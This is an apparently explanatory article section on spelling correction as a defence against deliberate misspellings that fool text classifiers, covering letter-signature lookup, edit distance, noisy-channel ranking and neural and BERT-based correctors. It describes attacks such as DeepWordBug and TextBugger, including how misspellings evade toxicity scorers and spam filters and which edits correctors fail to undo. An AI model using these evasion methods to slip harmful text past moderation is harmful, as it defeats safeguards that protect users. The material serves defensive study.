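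Pruthi and colleagues compared two neural word recognisers on film reviews in which nearly every longer word had a deliberate letter swap. The recogniser with a vocabulary of 10,000 words got 8.5% of words wrong, and the one with 78,470 words got 6.3% wrong. The researchers note that 5.25% of the test words had never appeared in the smaller recogniser's training text, which accounts for most of its errors. It made fewer mistakes than the larger one on words from its own training text. The two were also trained on different collections of reviews, so vocabulary size may not explain the whole difference. Fallback rules for unknown words can combine a small vocabulary with a large one.

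### Collisions in other languages

Sperduti and Moreo studied only English, and a corrector that works well in English may do much worse in other languages. Hebrew and Arabic build most words by inserting a root, usually of three consonants, into a fixed pattern. Many roots differ only in the order of their consonants. Lerner, Armstrong and Frost (2014) write in *What can we learn from learning models about sensitivity to letter-order* that anagrams are therefore very common in these languages, while in English, French and Spanish they are mostly accidental.

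Some of these anagrams remain ambiguous even when the first and last letters stay fixed. *Letter Position Dyslexia in Fingerspelling* gives the Hebrew example KVLIM ("cables"), which becomes KLVIM ("dogs") when two interior letters are swapped.

To test the effect of anagrams, Lerner and colleagues trained neural networks to connect spellings with meanings. They then swapped two interior letters in each word and measured how closely the networks' output matched their output for the original word, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

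To isolate the effect of anagrams, they first used two made-up vocabularies of five-letter words. The network scored 0.99 when no two words were anagrams and 0.59 when every word had an anagram. It had learned to ignore letter order only when order didn't affect meaning. Networks then trained on 3,000 real words from each language scored an average of 0.87 for English and 0.53 for Hebrew. These experiments used full anagrams, which are more common than collisions with fixed end letters, so the results don't show how many words a signature would confuse in Hebrew.

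Human readers show a similar difference. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, had Hebrew-English bilinguals read sentences with transposed letters, shown one word at a time in quick succession. The transpositions impaired reading much more in Hebrew than in English. Davis had earlier received a jumbled Hebrew version of the famous email from a contributor who called it "a REAL mess", as quoted on the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's page of translations. Davis suggested that Hebrew might have many more pairs like "salt" and "slat", but also that readers have less information because written Hebrew usually omits vowels.

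Turkish also has collisions, such as "altı" ("six") and "atlı" ("horseman"), or "çelik" ("steel") and "çilek" ("strawberry"). Güven and Friedmann (2019) list these pairs in *Developmental Letter Position Dyslexia in Turkish*, a study of 24 children with a form of dyslexia that makes letters seem to change places within a word. The children made letter-order errors on 10% of the words in which moving a letter could produce another word, and on none of the words in which it could not. Because the researchers chose the words for this property, their list doesn't show how common collisions are in Turkish text.

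Missing words are also a severe problem in Turkish, because writers can add many suffixes to a single stem. Güven and Friedmann's example is "güldüremediklerimizdensin", which has eight suffixes and means "you are the one that we were unable to make laugh". No dictionary could list every such word. Deorowicz and Ciura note that dictionaries for highly inflected languages typically contain millions of words, and that larger dictionaries make real-word errors more likely. A corrector could store stems and suffixes separately, but an interior swap can move a letter across the boundary between them, so that neither matches.

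## Correction by edit distance and word frequency

Signature lookup finds nothing for "beutiful", "beautriful" or "beautuful", but an ordinary spell checker can repair them. It looks for dictionary words within a few edits of the misspelling, and "beautiful" is one edit from each of the three. If several words are equally close, it usually picks the most common.

Programmers developed this method to correct typing errors, long before anyone used misspellings to attack neural networks. It handles more kinds of edit than a signature does, but it is less reliable on swaps unless it counts each one as a single edit, and it fails on words whose letters have moved a lot.

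### Counting the edits

Levenshtein distance is the simpler version of Damerau–Levenshtein distance, with only insertions, deletions and substitutions. A program can calculate it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let x be the misspelling, w a dictionary word, and D(i, j) the distance between the first i letters of x and the first j letters of w. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j letters takes j insertions, so

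D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

Every other value comes from three smaller cases:

D(i, j) = min[ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c ],

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of x is the same as the j-th letter of w, and 1 if it is different. The first option deletes a letter, the second inserts one, and the third keeps or replaces one. Here are the values for the misspelling "thier" (down the side) and the word "their" (across the top):

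| | – | t | h | e | i | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| r | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2. But "thier" is only one deletion from "tier" and one substitution from "thief". A corrector that picks the nearest word by Levenshtein distance will therefore choose one of those two over "their".

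Damerau–Levenshtein distance fixes this with a fourth option. If the last two letters of one beginning are the last two of the other in reverse order, so that xᵢ = wⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ₋₁ = wⱼ, the program also considers

D(i − 2, j − 2) + 1

and keeps it if it is smaller. This happens in the row for "e" and the column for "i", where "thie" meets "thei". The value there falls from 2 to 1, and so does the value in the bottom right cell. (Strictly speaking, this is a slightly restricted version of the distance, because it doesn't allow a further edit between two swapped letters.)

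Now all three words are one edit away:

| Candidate | Levenshtein distance | Distance with swaps as one edit | Same length as "thier" | Same end letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| their | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| tier | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| thief | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

If the corrector can assume that the attacker only swapped interior letters, it can select "their" from these three by length and end letters alone. A larger dictionary might also include "trier", which is one substitution away and passes both tests, but its interior letters are different and it is much rarer than "their". Word frequency would select "their" even without any assumption about the attacker.

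### Weighing frequency against likely errors

The noisy-channel model is the usual way to combine word frequency with the likelihood of an error. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace its use in spelling correction to researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM around 1990. The model treats a misspelling as a correct word that was distorted in a communication channel, so correction means finding the most probable original word.

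For an observed string x, the probability that the writer meant the word w is, by Bayes' rule,

P(w|x) = P(w)P(x|w) / P(x).

P(w) is how common the word is, and P(x|w) is the probability that someone who meant w would type x. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The corrector therefore chooses the word w that maximises

P(w)P(x|w).

The figures below are invented, and only illustrate the calculation for "thier".

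| Candidate w | P(w) | P("thier" given w) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| their | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| tier | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| thief | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

"Their" gets more than 99.8% of the total. Even if all three errors were equally likely, its share would be 100 times that of "tier", because it is 100 times as common in this example.

In real cases, the candidates' scores can be much closer. Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling "acress" with word counts from a corpus of about 404 million words and error counts from an earlier study. "Across" scores 2.8 billionths and "actress" 2.7, so the model outputs "across". But the writer meant "actress", in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress". Including the words on either side corrects the mistake, because the next word is "whose", which follows "actress" far more often than it follows "across".

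"Caress" is the only candidate in this example that involves a swap. It scores a thousandth as much as "across" because it is a rare word and typists seldom type "ac" for "ca". But an attacker has no reason to make the same errors as typists. Someone who wanted to hide "caress" might choose "acress" because a corrector will turn it into a different word. The usual attack constraints forbid this swap, since it moves the first letter, but the same problem arises with swaps inside words.

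A corrector that relies on word frequency will always change "colud" to "could", so it will never restore "cloud" from that spelling. Whenever two words are equally likely to produce the same misspelling, it will choose the more common one. This choice is right most often in ordinary text, but an attacker can target the rarer word.

Signature lookup is a special case of the noisy channel model. If P(x|w) is the same for every word w that x is a jumble of, and zero for all other words, then only words with the same signature as x remain, and the corrector picks the most frequent one. A corrector for typists also gives some probability to other edits, so it can repair "beutiful", but this adds candidates like "tier" and "thief" for "thier".

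For real-word errors, the corrector also needs the probability that the writer typed the intended word correctly. Jurafsky and Martin set this at 0.95 for the phrase "two of thew", in which "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. Given the two preceding words, "the" is then about 35 times as probable as "thew". A probability of 0.95 means that people get one word in 20 wrong. An attacker can push the error rate far below or far above that by misspelling one word in a long review or nearly every word in a short one.

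### Which errors are likely

In 1964 Fred Damerau found that more than 80% of typing errors were a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of adjacent letters (recounted in *LipSpell*, Araujo 2026). This is why many correctors consider only words one or two edits away from the misspelling.

The finding is about typing slips, but some people make larger errors. Among the misspellings Araujo used to test several correctors, 21% of those by learners of English and 46% of those by British schoolchildren were two or more edits from the right word. An attacker can choose any edit distance at which people still recognise the word.

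Some single edits are also much more likely than others. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple way to estimate their probabilities from lists of misspellings. For a swap, the program counts how often people typed two letters in reverse order and divides by how often those letters occur together. The estimate for "thier", given "their", is therefore

P("thier" | "their") = (times "ei" became "ie") / (times "ei" should have appeared).

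Similar tables cover the other three edits. They show, for instance, that people often confuse m and n, which sound alike and are next to each other on the keyboard. If no list of corrected errors is available, the program can start by treating all edits as equally likely, correct a set of misspellings, count the edits it made, and repeat with the new counts.

Another approach weights edits differently when calculating the edit distance. Araujo's corrector, LipSpell, weights letter replacements by how far apart the keys are. Replacing a letter with its immediate neighbour on the keyboard adds about 0.33 to the edit distance, and replacing it with one at least three key widths away adds 1. A swap adds 0.45. LipSpell also compares the pronunciations of words, so confusing the sounds "p" and "b" counts for less than confusing "p" and "t".

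These weights can help with the review that calls a film "the wirst of the year", where signature lookup chooses "wrist". "Worst", "wrist" and "first" are each one edit from "wirst", and "first" is the most common. A corrector that used only frequency would therefore choose "first", and the review would lose its criticism without looking wrong. Keyboard weights favour "worst", because o is next to i while f is some way from w. Whether that outweighs the difference in frequency depends on how the corrector balances the two. If the attacker were known never to change a first letter, the corrector could rule out "first".

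### Searching for candidates

Calculating the distance from a misspelling to every word in a large dictionary is slow. A simple alternative is to generate every string that is one edit away from the misspelling and keep those that are words. A string of n letters has n possible deletions, n − 1 swaps, 26n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions. The total is

n + (n − 1) + 26n + 26(n + 1) = 54n + 25.

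For "thier" this gives 295 strings, 286 of them distinct. To find words two edits away, the program repeats the process on each of the 295 strings, which produces about 95,000, again counting duplicates.

*Spelling Corrector in Python 3* (Norvig, 2007) applies this method in a short program that researchers often use as a baseline. The program leaves known words unchanged, so it misses errors that produce another real word. It replaces an unknown word with the most common known word one edit away, so "thier" becomes "their". If no known word is one edit away, it returns the most common one two edits away, and if there is none, it returns the input unchanged.

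A program that does compare the misspelling with dictionary words can skip most of them by checking their length. Substitutions and swaps don't change the length of a string, and each insertion or deletion changes it by one. A word w can therefore be within k edits of x only if

|len(x) − len(w)| ≤ k.

With k = 2, only words of three to seven letters can match "thier". If the attacker only swaps letters, the original word must have five letters.

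SymSpell, an open-source corrector that Wolf Garbe introduced in 2012, is much faster because it only ever deletes letters. For a maximum distance k it works as follows:

1. In advance, delete up to k letters from each dictionary word in every possible way, and store the word under each of the resulting strings.
2. When a misspelling arrives, delete up to k letters from it in the same way.
3. Collect all the dictionary words stored under any of those strings.
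4. Calculate the real distance to each of these words and discard those that are too far away.

Deleting one letter from "thier" gives "hier", "tier", "ther", "thir" and "thie". Deleting one from "their" gives "heir", "teir", "thir", "ther" and "thei". Both lists contain "ther" and "thir", because removing the same swapped letter from both words leaves the rest in the same order. The first list also contains "tier" itself and "thie", which is "thief" without its last letter, so the program finds "their", "tier" and "thief" as candidates.

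The last step is necessary because "other" and "there" also become "ther" when they lose a letter but are two edits from "thier".

Garbe (2022) writes in *Spelling correction & Fuzzy search* that an average five-letter word has about three million possible misspellings within three edits, but deleting up to three of its letters produces only 25 strings (5 with one deletion, 10 with two and 10 with three). According to Towards Data Science's *1000x faster Spelling Correction*, SymSpell took 0.033 milliseconds for a lookup within two edits and 0.18 milliseconds within three on an old laptop.

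A deletion index takes more memory than a signature table, which needs only one entry per word. Araujo built a deletion index for LipSpell with up to two deletions per word. For an English dictionary of 78,393 words, the index needed about 2.4 million entries, or roughly 30 per word, and the program used up to 497 megabytes of memory. For 777,340 Turkish words, the index needed 39 million entries and the program used more than 8 gigabytes.

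### Words too jumbled to find

The famous email about jumbled words spells "University" as "Uinervtisy". Both have the signature (u, eiinrstv, y), so signature lookup can restore the word immediately. But they are five edits apart, even when each swap counts as one:

- Swapping "ni" to make "in" takes one edit.
- Moving the v from before "er" to after it takes two.
- Exchanging the s and the t, which have an i between them, takes two more.

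A corrector that only considers words within two edits won't find "University", so it will either leave the word unchanged or replace it with a closer one.

Searching at a greater edit distance can recover more words, but it also brings in many more wrong candidates. At two edits, the candidates for "thier" include "the", "her", "there" and "other". "The" is far more common than "their", so a corrector that treated one edit and two edits as equally likely would return "the". If "the" were 25 times as common as "their", the corrector would return "their" only if it assigned the change from "the" to "thier" less than a twenty-fifth of the probability of the change from "their" to "thier".

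At five edits, the search becomes useless for short words. Five edits can turn "thier" into any word of five letters or fewer, so all of those words, including "zebra", would be candidates. Long words are less of a problem because they have fewer close neighbours. A corrector could therefore allow more edits in longer words, though that would make the search slower and the deletion index larger.

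For letter swaps, it makes more sense to try the signature first and use edit distance only if no word matches the signature. This combination would restore both "Uinervtisy" and "beutiful". It would still fail on "Uinervtsy", because the missing i changes the signature and the jumbling puts it too many edits from "University".

### Early tests against attacks

In 2018 and 2019, several research groups tested whether existing spelling correctors could protect text classifiers. The classifiers and commercial services they used are now old, but the tests clearly show that some edits are harder to undo than others.

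*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called DeepWordBug. It estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer, then misspells the most important words. The attacker only needs to see the classifier's outputs.

The researchers attacked a neural network that sorted news articles into four topics, then ran the altered articles through a Python spelling corrector. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 88.45%.

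| Edits in each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| One swap | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One substitution | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One deletion | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two substitutions | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two deletions | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Correction undid about 85% of the damage from single swaps, but only 26% of the damage from double deletions. An accuracy of 33.67% is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Deletions are probably so hard to repair because they remove information and leave a shorter string that is close to more words.

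Gao and colleagues allowed severe attacks of up to 30 edits per article, and the articles averaged about 41 words. They counted a swap as two edits, so an attack could swap letters in up to 15 words but make a single edit of another kind in up to 30. This makes single swaps look somewhat easier to correct than they are. The fairest comparison is with double deletions, which also use two edits per word, and the difference there is more than 40 points.

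*TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that alters a word in one of five ways: putting a space inside it, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character (as in "fo0lish"), or replacing the whole word with a similar one. For each word, the attacker uses whichever change most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer.

The researchers ran the altered texts through a context-aware Microsoft spell checker for 15 combinations of data and classifier, including commercial services from Google, Amazon and IBM. The attack success rate ranged from 58% to 100% before correction and from 15% to 43% afterwards. On film reviews, for example, it fell from 100% to 32% for Microsoft's sentiment classifier. On toxic comments, it fell only from 60% to 36% for Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective.

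In the attacks on Perspective and one other service, the spell checker corrected fewer than 40% of the swaps in toxic comments. It corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, most of which were already spelled correctly. *TextBugger* points out that an attacker who knows which changes a spell checker misses can use more of them.

In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) built a corrector specifically for deliberate misspellings. They altered the words that mattered most to a classifier, making at most two edits per word. These edits reduced a simple spam filter's accuracy on emails from 98% to 72%.

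One corrector first finds the dictionary words with the smallest Damerau–Levenshtein distance from the misspelling. It then picks the candidate whose word vector best fits those of up to four words on either side. A word vector is a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, that represents a word's meaning. Context helps with misspellings like "stupd", which is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud".

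| Corrector | Words corrected in online comments | Words corrected in spam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| Ekphrasis, for social media text | 71.3% | 63.9% |
| PyEnchant, a general spell checker | 47.6% | 61.8% |
| Google's spell checker | 32.3% | 52.6% |

One comment contained "anti American ahte groups", with the first two letters of "hate" swapped. Ekphrasis changed "ahte" to "ate", and Google's checker left it unchanged. "Ahte" poses the same problem as "thier" because, under plain Levenshtein distance, "ate" is one edit away and "hate" is two.

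The new corrector was much less useful on misspellings made by people. On 571 real tweets with spelling errors, it raised a hate-speech classifier's average score across three categories from 0.727 to 0.737, where 1 is perfect. The other correctors made no difference. The new corrector also introduced errors, such as changing the abusive abbreviation "kys" to "keys", after which the classifier mislabelled the tweet.

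DeepWordBug targeted the classifier alone, and the researchers added the corrector later, so the accuracy figures after correction are probably too optimistic.

### LipSpell and ordinary misspellings

Research on edit distance continues, mostly for ordinary spelling errors. Araujo published LipSpell in November 2026. It finds candidates with the two-deletion index and a second index based on how words sound, then ranks them by a score that combines four measures:

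score = log P(w) − 4 × (edit distance) − 1.5 × (keyboard distance) − 4 × (pronunciation distance).

Araujo chose the weights by testing different values on 800 other misspellings. The main English test used six lists of misspellings with known corrections. Each corrector received each misspelling without the rest of the sentence and got a point if its first suggestion was right. Aspell and Hunspell are widely used open-source spell checkers. The last two columns split LipSpell's results by the number of edits in the misspelling.

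| Misspellings | Aspell | Hunspell | Norvig's method | LipSpell | LipSpell, one edit | LipSpell, two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvig's first list (270) | 75.6% | 64.4% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 65.2% |
| Norvig's second list (400) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 82.3% | 48.9% |
| Aspell's own list (516) | 58.7% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 56.4% | 73.8% | 35.9% |
| Wikipedia (300) | 83.3% | 55.3% | 78.0% | 81.7% | 86.5% | 57.1% |
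| British schoolchildren (300) | 26.7% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 13.1% |
| Learners of English (1,000) | 72.8% | 66.9% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 86.5% | 42.9% |

LipSpell did better than Hunspell and Norvig's method on all six lists, and better than Aspell on three. But it was much less accurate on every list when the misspelling contained two or more edits. For the schoolchildren's errors, the two-deletion index included the right word among its candidates only 57% of the time, and the sound index raised this to 78%.

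Most of LipSpell's advantage over Norvig's method came from these harder errors. For example, "semetary" is two edits from both "cemetery" and "secretary". Norvig's method chooses "secretary", while LipSpell treats "ce" and "se" as sounding alike and chooses "cemetery". Removing word frequency from the score lowered performance by between 4 and 8 percentage points on the four English lists where Araujo tried this.

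Araujo did not test LipSpell on deliberate attacks. Its deletion index and swap cost should help with single swaps, but comparing pronunciations may not help much with heavily jumbled words, because moving the letters changes how a word sounds. Like Norvig's method, LipSpell leaves any word in its dictionary unchanged.

After Araujo adjusted LipSpell's weights for Hebrew, its first suggestion was right for 75% of 122 misspellings, and the right word was among its first five suggestions for 98%. On Norvig's first English list, the figures were 79% and 93%. When the first suggestion was wrong, the right word was often among the next four, and the rest of the sentence might have shown which was correct.

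## Recognising words from letters and context

Signature lookup restores "Uinervtisy" but not "beutiful", and a search within two edits does the reverse. A neural network can restore both and can use the surrounding words to choose between candidates that fit the letters equally well.

Sakaguchi and colleagues built an influential corrector of this kind, the semi-character recurrent network. It takes a sentence one word at a time and outputs a correctly spelled word for each. "Semi-character" means it uses all the letters of a word but only part of their order.

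### How the network turns letters into a word

The network processes each word in three steps:

1. It converts the letters into a list of numbers.
2. A recurrent layer combines this list with a memory of the earlier words.
3. An output layer gives each of 10,000 words a probability, and the network outputs the most probable one.

The list of numbers has three parts, each with one position for every character the network can handle. There are 76 of these: capital letters, small letters and 24 symbols. In the first part, the position of the word's first letter holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. The last part does the same for the last letter. The middle part counts how often each character occurs in between. For "beautiful", the three parts are

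first = {b: 1}, interior = {a: 1, e: 1, f: 1, i: 1, t: 1, u: 2}, last = {l: 1},

with 0 everywhere else. Together they make 3 × 76 = 228 numbers.

The 228 numbers are the signature in another form, because you can work out the sorted interior "aefituu" from the interior counts, and the counts from the sorted interior. Two words therefore get the same numbers exactly when they have the same signature, if capitals count as separate letters.

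The recurrent layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common design for processing sequences. At the n-th word it updates its memory c by the rule

cₙ = fₙcₙ₋₁ + aₙgₙ.

Here gₙ is new information calculated from the current word and the layer's previous output. The factors fₙ and aₙ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Training determines how the layer sets them.

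The output layer then calculates a score s for each word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over all 10,000 words v.

A jumble doesn't change the 228 numbers, so it can't change the output, even if an attacker jumbles every word in the sentence. "I have just singed the from" gives the network the same input as "I have just signed the form". The network still has to choose between "singed" and "signed" and between "from" and "form", but the jumbling doesn't affect the context it uses to choose. Training the network on jumbled text is therefore the same as training it on correct text.

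Other edits do change the input, but only slightly:

| Edit | Misspelling | Change in the interior counts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | beuatiful | none |
| Drop | beutiful | a falls from 1 to 0 |
| Add | beautriful | r rises from 0 to 1 |
| Keyboard | beautuful | i falls from 1 to 0, u rises from 2 to 3 |

An exact lookup fails if even one count is wrong. The network calculates its scores from all the numbers, so "beautiful" often still scores highest when one or two of them change slightly. Training on misspelled words makes this more likely.

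### Tests on jumbles, deletions and insertions

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the network on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and tested it on another 2,416. They altered every word of four or more letters in one of three ways: jumbling the interior letters, deleting an interior letter or inserting one. The network restored 98.96% of the jumbled words, 85.74% of those with a deletion and 96.70% of those with an insertion. Enchant, an open-source spell checker, restored 57.15%, 37.01% and 88.54% respectively.

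Two commercial checkers limited how much text the researchers could submit, so they compared all the systems on a subset of 50 sentences. CharCNN, another neural network, processes the letters of each word in order.

| Corrector | Jumble | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 99.44% | 85.56% | 97.04% |
| Enchant | 57.59% | 35.37% | 89.63% |
| Commercial checker A | 54.81% | 60.19% | 93.52% |
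| Commercial checker B | 54.26% | 71.67% | 73.52% |
| CharCNN | 16.18% | 19.76% | 35.53% |

The three spell checkers did badly on long jumbled words, probably because they rely on edit distance. In the famous email, Enchant changed "Uinervtisy" to "Nerviness", checker A changed it to "Inertias" and checker B left it unchanged. The semi-character network restored "University" and made one mistake in the whole text, changing "rscheearch" to "research" instead of "researcher".

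CharCNN's poor results suggest that the semi-character network does well on jumbled words mainly because it ignores letter order. With 50 units in its recurrent layer instead of 650, the network still restored 98.48% of jumbled words, and the model file took up only 2 megabytes. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not compare it with a signature table, which might have done almost as well on jumbles. The network has a clearer advantage on deletions and insertions, for which a signature table usually contains no match.

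Deletions are harder to correct than insertions because they remove information. After an insertion, all the original letters are still there, and the corrector only has to identify the extra one. "Beautriful" has seven different interior letters, so there are seven candidates for the extra letter. After a deletion, the missing letter could be any of 26.

Short words are the hardest to recover. "Mess", "mass" and "miss" all become "mss" when they lose their vowel, so the network receives identical input for all three. Only context can separate them, and it isn't always enough. In the email, the letters "can be a total mess", but "a total mass" is also plausible.

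A deletion can also produce another word, as when "place" becomes "pace". In this test, every word of four or more letters had lost one letter, so "pace" always came from a five-letter word, and a network trained on such text can learn that. In ordinary text, "pace" is usually the word the writer intended.

### Jumbled beginnings and endings, and longer context

The researchers also trained versions of the network that ignore more of the letter order. One adds the last letter to the interior counts, so it tolerates jumbling everywhere except at the beginning of a word. Another adds the first letter instead, and a third counts all letters together, like the all-letters key.

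| Letters that may move | Words restored | Typical confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Interior only | 98.96% | there/three, form/from, trial/trail |
| Interior and last | 98.68% | being/begin, quiet/quite |
| First and interior | 98.12% | creditors/directors, views/wives |
| All | 96.79% | center/recent, licensed/declines |

Most errors involve words that the network's input can't distinguish, and each looser version adds new confusions to the old ones. The first letter helps the network more than the last, as it did for the human readers in Rayner and colleagues' experiment. All four versions also often confuse capital and small letters, as in "Under" and "under". The test counts these as errors, but they would hardly matter to most users.

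Even the loosest version restored almost 97% of words, far more than the spell checkers did on the easier jumbles. This suggests that context resolves many of the collisions, since the all-letters key affects a large share of running text.

A longer context made little difference. When training took only the current word into account, the network restored 98.69% of words with jumbled interior letters. Including the two preceding words raised this to 98.96%, and including nine gave 98.95%. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the networks trained with context learned faster. Most jumbled words have only one possible original, so context is rarely needed to identify it. Context probably matters more when letters are deleted, but the researchers reported this comparison only for jumbled words.

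The network also processes a sentence from left to right, so it can't use words that come later. In "The trail lasted three weeks and the jury acquitted him", the clues that point to "trial" all come after the word.

### Words outside the vocabulary

Pruthi and colleagues objected that this test included only words in the network's vocabulary. A corrector that had learned only a handful of words could therefore score 100%.

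The 10,000 words covered about 54,000 of the 56,000 words in the test text, so the test left out roughly one word in 28. The share left out is probably higher among words long enough to attack, because short words tend to be common. This might be a small problem for ordinary text, but an attacker can choose words the corrector lacks.

Pruthi and colleagues built their own version for film reviews. Its recurrent layer processes each sentence in both directions, so that it can use later words too. They trained it on reviews containing all four kinds of edit and limited its vocabulary to 10,000 words. When the network judges that a word is outside this vocabulary, it outputs an "unknown" symbol. They tried three fallbacks for these cases. Suppose "downbeat" is missing from the vocabulary and an attacker writes "dwonbeat":

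- Pass-through leaves the word as it is, so the classifier receives "dwonbeat".
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback consults a second network with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews, which may restore "downbeat".

They then misspelled every word of four or more letters in a set of test reviews, except very common ones, and measured the word error rate. The best freely available spell checker they found was After the Deadline. For the last column, they chose one of the four edits at random for each word.

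| Corrector | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 7.2% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Large network alone | 6.3% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Small network, pass-through | 8.5% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Small network, neutral word | 8.7% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Small network, background | 5.4% | 8.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.9% |

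The two networks together made fewer errors than either did alone, because the small one is more accurate on the words it covers and the large one can restore words that the small one doesn't cover. On mixed edits, adding the large network lowered the error rate from 10.2% to 6.9%.

After the Deadline handled swaps better than the small network with either simple fallback, and it handled keyboard errors better than every network. The neural correctors were therefore not better on every type of error, even in text that resembled their training data. Their clearest advantage was on added letters.

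Pass-through and the neutral word have similar error rates because neither can restore an unknown word that an attacker has changed. They affect a classifier quite differently, though, because pass-through leaves the misspelling in the text while the neutral word replaces it.

### Correctors built on BERT

The semi-character network learns only from its own training text, while a model like BERT has already learned from far more. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, compared both approaches in a toolkit of ten correctors. In one, BERT splits a misspelled word into subword tokens, the corrector averages BERT's vectors for those tokens, and an output layer chooses a word from a vocabulary of 100,000. Another gives the semi-character network additional vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

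The main test used essays by learners of English, with nearly 70,000 spelling mistakes. A smaller test had 322 sentences, each containing a misspelling that could stand for two or more words. For example, "thaught" means "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" but "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship". According to the researchers, a corrector that ignores context can get at most 50% of these sentences right.

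| Corrector | Misspellings corrected, essays | All words right afterwards, essays | Ambiguous misspellings corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspell | 48.7% | 68.0% | 18.9% |
| JamSpell | 68.9% | 97.2% | 52.3% |
| Semi-character network | 76.7% | 96.0% | 65.9% |
| BERT | 79.1% | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Semi-character network with ELMo | 79.8% | 96.5% | 69.7% |

BERT helped most with ambiguous misspellings, where it did about as well as the commercial service Grammarly (71.4%). But it also changed many correct words in the essays. Misspellings made up 6.8% of the words, so 93.2% were correct to begin with. BERT raised this only to 93.4%, so it spoiled almost as many words as it repaired. It did much better on another set of essays, raising the share of correct words from about 94% to 97.9%.

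The type of error used in training also mattered. When Jayanthi and colleagues trained the semi-character network on random edits, it corrected 64.2% of the learners' mistakes. Training it on misspellings modelled on real ones raised this to 76.0%. Similarly, a corrector for deliberate attacks needs to train on examples of the attacker's edits, except for jumbles, which don't change the semi-character input.

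Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, took a different approach that needs no training on misspellings. Their corrector works much like the noisy-channel model, with BERT in place of word frequencies:

1. Calculate an edit distance from each word in the sentence to the entries in BERT's vocabulary, and give closer entries a higher probability.
2. Hide one word and have BERT calculate how well each entry would fit the gap. The other words may be misspelled too, so BERT receives a weighted mixture of the candidates for each of them.
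3. Multiply the two probabilities for each entry.
4. Repeat for other words, using the improved probabilities as context.

The corrector also considers several ways of dividing the text into words, and a second language model, GPT, helps to choose between the results.

Ordinary edit distance works badly on heavily jumbled words, so one version adds an anagram distance, 2m + 1, where m is the number of letters that occur in one word but not the other. It uses whichever distance is smaller. "Uinervtisy" is five edits from "University", but its anagram distance is 1 because m is zero.

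The researchers tested this on 400 sentences containing words with jumbled interior letters. They measured how closely the restored sentences matched the originals in meaning and how many character edits still separated the two.

| Corrector | Similarity in meaning | Edits remaining per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pyspellchecker | 0.44 | 9.3 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' network | 0.52 | 7.0 |
| BERT-Defense, ordinary edit distance | 0.54 | 9.9 |
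| BERT-Defense with anagram distance | 0.84 | 2.8 |

BERT's knowledge of language helped little until the corrector had a suitable way to compare letters. Jumbling doesn't change the input to Pruthi and colleagues' network, so its low score is probably due to its training on film reviews. The test sentences came from other sources and probably contained many words outside its vocabulary. The network also introduced more errors into unaltered sentences than BERT-Defense did, but it took a tenth of a second per sentence, while BERT-Defense took eight seconds.

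### Correctors built on newer language models

Researchers now also build correctors by further training a general language model on pairs of misspelled and correct text. In *LMSpell*, Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025) regard English spelling correction as more or less solved and test nine other languages. They trained several models on about 5,000 sentences per language and scored them out of 100, penalising wrong corrections more than missed errors. In French, Google's Gemma 2 scored 87, JamSpell 47 and Aspell 37. In Turkish, where words missing from dictionaries are a severe problem, Gemma 2 scored 75, JamSpell 33 and Aspell 7.

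Such models can also add text that was not in the input, and Gunathilake and colleagues had to adapt their scoring method to allow for this. A semi-character network can output a wrong word, but it always outputs one word for each word it receives.

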